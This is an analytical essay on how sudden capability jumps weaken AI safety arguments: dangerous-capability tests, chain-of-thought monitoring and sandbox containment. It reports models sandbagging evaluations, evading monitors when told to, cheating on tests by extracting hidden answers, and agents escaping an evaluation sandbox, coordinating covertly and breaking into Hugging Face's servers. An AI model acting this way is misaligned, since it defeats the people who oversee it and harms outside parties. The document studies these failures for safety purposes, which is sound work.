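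The precursor and the dangerous ability may also arrive together, for example through a better elicitation method. Testing more often doesn't help in that case, because models never have the precursor alone. A direct test can still find the dangerous ability, but only after a model already has it.

### Misuse and autonomous action

How much a missed ability matters depends on who might use it. If the concern is misuse by people, testers need to be at least as good as attackers at finding what a model can do, but they don't need to find everything. Developers have an advantage because they can test a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for inability.

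Barnett and Thiergart accept that such tests could work in principle, but doubt that current ones are good enough. The advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the weights, and a hostile state may have specialists that the testers lack. Barnett and Thiergart note that such a state might not bother with a model less capable than its own staff, unless the model allowed attacks on a larger scale than people could manage.

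Tests must meet a much higher standard for a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes. Such a model may use abilities that no tester brought out, so testers would have to find something close to the limit of what it can do. It may also sandbag, deliberately doing worse on tests than it could. Barnett and Thiergart point out that fine-tuning can't counter this when the skill is an attack that people have not yet discovered, because nobody has examples to train on.

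There is already some evidence of sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo also found that the model was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research when told to, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. The sabotage tasks were short, ran in a sandbox, and did not test whether the model could hide the sabotage.

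### When a test runs out of room

A test can find the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then fits a curve to each model's results that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at nearly all the long tasks, there are so few failures that a wide range of time horizons fits the data.

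METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices as models approached the top of its task suite. On May 8, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Above that length, the suite cannot reliably distinguish a moderate improvement from a very large one.

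METR (2026) evaluated the next model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

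| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | Far above the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is based on the assumption that a model that cheated could not have done the task honestly, which may be false. The highest includes credit for skills the model never showed. The cheating is also evidence of hacking ability, because finding a flaw in a test environment is a form of hacking.

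METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement was reasonable, but it assumes smooth progress, and METR can no longer check that assumption with a test that has reached its ceiling.

AISI has a similar problem with its suite of cyberattack tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. It therefore keeps the limit and a simple scaffold, which let it compare models over time but understate what they can do. A developer should not use such scores to argue that a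 model cannot do something.

Evaluators can write harder tasks, but these are expensive, and people also have to attempt them or at least estimate how long they would take. METR published its next update in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Evaluators can therefore still find models' limits with harder tests, at least on work that requires judgement.

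### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones, the range that would take an expert about 20 hours, has 32 steps. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes it as a network of around 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without passwords or other credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it controls the network.

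AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, taking over the network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, six more than the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 and never took over the network.

The step count worked as a gradual score and gave AISI a warning, because Opus 4.6 was already halfway through. This is close to the case where a precursor appears in time, although nobody could have predicted the date of the first full attack from a step count of 16. The scores were still rising when the models reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so these results are lower bounds.

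By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, meaning a version saved later in its training. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck as the reason for that improvement, but the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. It succeeded there in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial control systems. In April, AISI had warned against reading too much into the earlier version's failure on this range, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching those systems. An inability argument based on that failure would have held for about a month, even without Anthropic releasing a new model.

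Neither range had active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty, which limits what the successes show. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but AISI cannot say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI also expects ranges without defences to become too easy to tell the best models apart, and is building harder ones.

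### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, sets two thresholds for hacking. A model is at the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at the Critical level if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

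On February 5, 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI uses three sets of tests and considers success on all of them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one set, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. On OpenAI's own cyber range, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the two models did equally well on capture-the-flag exercises, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed every challenge when Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

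Six months later, on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Since the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other expert-led tests, it escaped the sandbox of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an account with few privileges.

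The evidence for the Critical rating is stronger than the evidence for the High one because it consists of things Astra did. The rating rose from High to Critical between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra, which shows how little time a developer may have.

### Detection before release

A defender of testing can reply that the tests worked, and that a jump is dangerous only if nobody looks for it. OpenAI identified Astra's abilities before it released the model on September 3, delayed parts of the release, and initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. AISI found that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network before criminals had done so on a real one.

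For misuse by customers, this is largely right. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that sufficiently thorough tests could catch even a sudden ability in time for the developer to withhold the model. That requires testers as good as the likely attackers, weights that nobody can steal, a developer willing to delay, and a margin for better scaffolding after release. The record of successes somewhat overstates how well the tests work, though, because a dangerous ability that every tester missed would not appear in the record until somebody used that ability.

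The reply fails if the harm happens before release. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra when the company realised that the model might be Critical, and the company had to pause internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements. The tests came before the release to customers, but too late to decide what protections Astra needed when staff began working with it. OpenAI acknowledges that unauthorised actions by a model are a risk during internal development as well as after release.

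The July attack on Hugging Face shows that harm can occur during a test. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the safeguards it then had in place for customers would have prevented the attack, but they didn't apply to this internal evaluation.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), models like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as their developers intend, before staff can use them internally. The same document reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions, so this is evidence that the model can evade monitors, not that it tends to. But even a reliable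 check before internal use comes after at least some of the training, when a model may already have run code and used tools for many hours.

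## What does a jump do to monitoring that relies on the model being weak?

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can be useful even when the model is very capable, as long as the model stays bad at thinking without writing and at controlling what it writes. GPT-6 Astra was much better at both than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why written reasoning can give a model away

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that transformers, which include nearly all leading models, have to use their written text as working memory for any long enough series of steps that build on one another. A transformer produces each token in one pass through a stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can't go back to an earlier layer during that pass. It can return only as a written token, which the model reads on the next pass.

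The safety argument has three steps:

1. Serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, take long planning, and the model cannot do that much planning without writing.
2. The model cannot keep telltale content out of what it writes.
3. A monitor can read the text and recognise the danger.

Korbak and co-authors think people can usually read a model's written reasoning because models learn from human writing and keep using words in much the same way. Reinforcement learning also tends to reward only the final answer, which puts little pressure on a model to make its reasoning look innocent. But they warn that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

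They also distinguish a model that *needs* to write down its reasoning from one that merely *tends* to. Only the need supports a claim about what the model cannot do. The tendency is useful but unreliable. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an example from 2025, in which Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

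### Thinking more without writing

A model that can reason further in a single pass weakens the first step. AISI measured this with competition mathematics problems that the models had to answer without written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's 50% time horizon on these problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

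Suppose a harmful plan takes an hour of this kind of thought. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall short by a factor of about 17 and Astra by a factor of about two. Nobody knows how much a harmful plan really requires, and skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to planning an attack. Still, an eightfold gain from one model to its successor would use up most safety margins that a developer might have considered generous.

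Astra's architecture may be part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through some of the same layers more than once. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes this as letting a model think longer before it writes each token. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning.

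Ordinary progress has a similar effect. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss. Each larger pretraining run lowers the loss, so developers may weaken this safeguard without changing the architecture.

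*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers need to test which dangerous abilities a model has without its chain of thought. The case for monitoring therefore depends on another dangerous-capability test, and a model's failure on that test is as hard to interpret as a failure on any other.

### More control over the writing

The second step depends on how well a model can control its reasoning text. Researchers measure this with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't avoid a word on request probably can't disguise a plan either.

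In March 2026, most of the 13 or so leading models tested scored below 10% on controlling their own reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2, told not to write "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning seemed to help monitoring, since it cut the models' control by more than a factor of ten.

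Six months later, OpenAI reported results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 had followed the instruction in only 1.7% of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier pattern. A developer who had extrapolated from the March results would have expected further training to make the model easier to monitor.

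OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it, and it doesn't think the architecture explains the change. Pachocki and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) notes that this kind of training usually rewards correct answers or the right format, so it doesn't directly keep the reasoning revealing.

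AISI found that Astra's control diminishes considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra a programming job along with a secret mathematics problem that took at least 1,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught Astra working on the problem every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

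This is the best evidence that the first two steps still hold for hard tasks. However, the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, and a real monitor may not know what to look for. OpenAI's conclusion is also an inability argument, so better elicitation or the next model could overturn it.

### Work that the monitor cannot judge

The third step fails if the model's work becomes too complex for the monitor, even when the model hides nothing. Developers often use an older or smaller model as the monitor. OpenAI's standard monitorability tests used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor Astra. A capability jump widens the gap between the model and its monitor unless the developer also improves the monitor.

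There are some signs that monitoring is becoming less reliable. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often uses unclear phrases, although a reader can generally follow its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, one monitor had access to both the reasoning and the actions in a successful act of sabotage but did not rate them suspicious enough to flag.

Long tasks are also harder to monitor because a monitor may have to connect actions that look harmless individually. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for such tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring access for a limited group.

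Sandbagging may be the hardest case. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or underperformed deliberately. To tell the difference, a monitor that has access only to actions would need to estimate what the model can do, which a weaker monitor would have trouble estimating well. But none of these results isolates the effect of the monitor's strength, which would require running monitors of several strengths on the same records.

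### What monitors caught and missed

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and answers, or both. It scored them with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of misbehaviour flagged) × (share of innocent behaviour cleared)

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing.

When nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, its reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. The monitor with access to both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra too. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to short or empty chains of thought, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Astra's actions were easier to monitor than its predecessor's, but sometimes because it was worse at concealment. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra was clumsier at concealing them.

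OpenAI then told Astra to evade its monitors. The results depended heavily on what kind of misconduct the monitor had to find.

| What Astra was told to do secretly | Monitor that saw only the reasoning | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge | Caught less than 11% (nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol) | Caught close to 0% |
| Do badly on software tasks | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |
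| Attack a decoy system | Caught much less than the 100% it caught when Astra didn't know about it | Caught 100% |
| Sabotage a replica of OpenAI's services | Missed more than with GPT-5.6 Sol | Caught nearly all |

For the first two tasks, the monitor in the right-hand column was part of OpenAI's general monitoring system and not specialised for sandbagging, which may explain some of its failures. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Seeing the model's actions helps greatly when the harmful act is conspicuous, such as an attack on a decoy, but hardly at all when the model misbehaves by doing less than it could.

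### Monitoring as one layer

OpenAI released Astra despite these results and extended monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. It regards the model's alignment as the main protection against misconduct. Monitoring shows the company how its models behave and adds protection when something goes wrong. OpenAI also stresses that most of the evasion occurred because testers asked for it.

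To show that Astra is less inclined to misbehave, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 real internal programming tasks in a simulation. A monitor flagged Astra's actions for serious misconduct 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 times. This is relevant evidence, but Astra could also be harder to catch, which would explain some of the drop. In 9.6% of cases, Astra wrote that it might be taking a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop was about as large when OpenAI left those cases out, but the models could have suspected a test in other cases without writing it down.

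In effect, OpenAI has changed its argument, at least for some tasks, from the claim that a model *cannot* evade its monitor to the claim that it *will not* try. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the developer now relies on trustworthiness rather than inability. The decoy test gives some reason for caution about the new claim. When testers mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. The same hint made no clear difference in the test of dangerous knowledge.

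OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the advance of models until there are more reliable ways to supervise them, according to Exame. The company has said it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critique from September, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer be able to do its current job.

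OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found it better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, doubts that OpenAI has a plan to fix the problem.

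Pachocki and colleagues call scores for models' control over their reasoning and for unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for the danger. Inc. Russia reports that in some of their tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Pachocki and colleagues still conclude that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models grow more capable.

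### Can monitors keep up?

A jump in capability can also improve monitoring, because a developer can assign its newest model to watch the others, and a stronger model should follow longer plans and notice subtler signs. Monitors can also use evidence beyond what the model writes, such as its internal activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that starts with activation probes, which are small detectors that look for patterns in that activity. Reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full record before deciding whether to involve a person.

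Probes are promising because they don't depend on the model writing anything down. But a new model has different internal activity, so a developer has to check that probes built for the old one still work.

A stronger monitor may also do worse when it has more to read. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which the older GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. Persuasive excuses in the reasoning are a plausible explanation. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Exame adds that in other studies, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed, so the finding may not generalise.

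A developer therefore needs to upgrade the monitor before, or at the same time as, the model it watches, and measure what the new monitor catches on the new model. A higher general capability score can't replace that measurement. This is difficult during training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment and relies more heavily on monitoring and sandboxing, because the model's abilities are changing and the strongest available monitor may be its predecessor.

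Keeping up also takes more computation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* put the extra computation for monitoring during development at about 20%. A developer can instead make the model easier to monitor by using a smaller one that reasons at length, which can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, but this also requires more computation. If monitorability falls during training, Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier checkpoint, which would mean losing some of the ability the model had gained since then.

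## What does a jump do to containment?

Sandboxes and network barriers consist of software, and nearly all software has flaws. Containment works as long as the model inside cannot find and use them. Suppose that each way out requires some minimum level of skill, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₙ. A model with skill *a* then stays inside while

*a* < min(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ)

Engineers strengthen containment by closing the easiest escape routes, which raises the level of capability a system needs to get out. A capability jump can take the system past that level, so an enclosure can fail even though nobody has changed it.

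A flaw can go unnoticed for a long time before anyone can exploit it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one in a widely used data-compression tool. Programmers corrected the mistake in the source code in February 2026 without knowing it was a security problem, and did not release a new version. Later that year, OpenAI's agents discovered that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on affected systems.

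The number of copies of a model also matters. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of finding a way out, then

P(at least one agent escapes) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, the chance that a given agent escapes, is one in 10,000, a trial with 100 agents has a 99% chance of producing no escapes. With 20,000 agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one escapes. If one does and the agents can communicate, the others can copy a method they could not have discovered themselves.

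### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of its 898 tasks requires a model to exploit a particular vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Because OpenAI's safeguards for customers did not apply to this test, safety depended heavily on containment.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) describes the isolation the company was relying on. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents could install software through an internal package service, which could download packages from outside. OpenAI assumed agents could not use this service to browse the internet or contact one another.

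Both assumptions were wrong. Agents left messages for each other in the package service, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

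OpenAI invited outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 joined the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

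Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the vulnerability they had to use could not give them the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without a break-in. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

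An unreleased research model did most of the work, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The two models were similar in size, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A developer who judged risk by a model's size would have had no reason to contain the research model more strongly.

The outside investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse them. They did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings or its response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

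### Warnings and discovery

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before the breach. This timeline follows its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Tried to reach the internet through the package service and began leaving notes there | No response reported |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed at around this time |
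| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the service | Investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, blocked the known routes and restarted the tests |
| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again and created new message boards | No response reported |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
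| July 19–20 | Gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and linked its agents to the breach |

Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's security software flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face, but it exposed the attack when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised some of the credentials from its own investigation.

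Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. OpenAI concedes that some "could have triggered an earlier response". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. When they rebuilt the service, they fixed a particular flaw but did not reconsider whether the enclosure could hold models this capable.

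OpenAI later assessed how its newer safeguards would have performed. It estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also replayed a set of the agents' records through the system that reviews risky actions in its coding product. That system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

The result is encouraging, since a day is long enough to shut down a test. But OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and a new kind of escape might be harder to recognise. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. In June, staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym but let the test continue.

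### Other escapes

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* mentions similar disclosures from Anthropic. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April.

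OpenAI had another escape on September 20, after it had begun strengthening its defences. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that a research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool didn't help, and it tried to reach search engines directly but failed. It then found a misconfigured network service that forwarded requests to the internet, and used it to question a public chatbot.

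This time, monitoring detected the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. However, the system that should have stopped the run automatically did not work, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. The consequences were far milder than in July, but the enclosure had failed again.

### Greater ability or a faulty set-up?

The models may have escaped because they had become capable enough to defeat enclosures that were adequate for their predecessors. If so, developers need stronger enclosures for each new generation. Alternatively, the enclosures may have had mistakes that a less capable model could also have exploited, in which case careful inspection might have prevented most of the escapes.

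The July escape is good evidence for the first explanation. Agents found several unknown flaws in the package service, including new ones after OpenAI had rebuilt it. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites unnamed people familiar with the attack, who said a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for one like it. The same article describes an earlier case in which a researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system. The model escaped, then went further than the researcher had asked and found a way to the wider internet.

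But the set-up in July had faults that agents could exploit without exceptional skill. The package service was not designed to keep its users apart, and agents could leave messages for each other using only the permissions they needed to install software. On July 19, agents also used an already public flaw in the operating system. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called some of the outside services "poorly configured environments", as Formosa Deportiva's *New details in the OpenAI Hugging Face hack* reports.

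The July attack therefore supports both explanations. Isolation between the agents was weak from the start, while the barrier to the internet failed because the agents found flaws that OpenAI did not know about. Each failure made the other worse, because the agents shared what they discovered. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the break-ins that the research model had worked out.

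Anthropic's three cases and OpenAI's September incident fit the second explanation better, since all involved misconfigured environments. Ability may still have mattered. The September model had to find that an obscure service could carry its questions, and a weaker one might have stopped when its search tool failed. A misconfiguration is one more flaw in the enclosure, with a low value of *d*, and models become more likely to find it as they improve.

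Developers could separate the two explanations by running an older model in the same environment, with as many copies and as much time as the newer one. If the older model also escapes, the enclosure was already inadequate. If only the newer model escapes, its greater ability probably explains the escape. Equal time matters because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

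Outside contractors could be another shared cause. Several laboratories may use the same company to build or run their tests, so one mistake by that company could expose all of them. The resulting escapes would look like an industry-wide jump in ability even if no model had improved. OpenAI has acknowledged incidents involving AISI and Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex. But Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described these incidents as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

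Neither explanation accounts for why the agents tried to escape. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the research model's training runs, and that some had earned rewards for it. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task, in some cases more than a hundredfold. That makes an escape less likely, but the models can still attempt one.

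### A rebuilt training environment

On July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, it blocked outbound network access from the affected research environment and cut off the package service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists further changes made by mid-August, including stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter limits on network traffic and fewer standing permissions. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Its technical report describes a design that assumes a model may take over any single machine or service and puts separate barriers behind each one.

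After the September escape, OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes an "offline world" where models can still practise searching and browsing, using stored copies of web pages. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks earlier.

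The new environment keeps some outside connections because OpenAI needs them to run and monitor its experiments. To test these connections, OpenAI gave teams of agents isolated copies of its infrastructure, along with code and configuration details. The agents ran on its models with the strongest hacking abilities. They found vulnerabilities in almost every service that was still connected, which gave them limited forms of internet access. Some agents escaped from virtual machines, and others exchanged information between tasks that OpenAI had isolated from each other.

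OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. The results suggest that its earlier improvements would not have stopped a determined model of similar ability. They also support this method of testing, since the agents found routes that OpenAI's engineers had left open even after two serious incidents.

Giving the attacking agents inside information about the enclosure partly makes up for a lack of skill, because a model in training would have to discover those details itself. The test can therefore provide some assurance about a slightly stronger model. But it can't establish how much stronger a model can be before that assurance no longer holds, and a model may gain ability during the training run that the enclosure has to contain.

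In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

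## Why can these arguments fail together, and what would keep their failures apart?

METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that could hide an agent's actions from monitoring. Exploiting a weakness like that takes much the same skill as breaking out of a sandbox, so an agent that could do one could probably do the other. A safety case that lists monitoring and containment as separate protections may therefore depend on the same assumption for both, that the agent lacks this skill.

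### Common-cause failure

Engineers who protect power stations or aircraft usually use several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. This approach is called defence in depth. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the chance of an accident falls quickly as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

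When one cause defeats several safeguards, as when a flood stops every backup generator in a basement, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The standard way to allow for it is the beta factor, β, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines as the probability that a common cause takes out the other safeguards too. For two identical safeguards that each fail with probability *p*, a simple version of the model is

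P(both fail) = β × *p* + ((1 − β) × *p*)²

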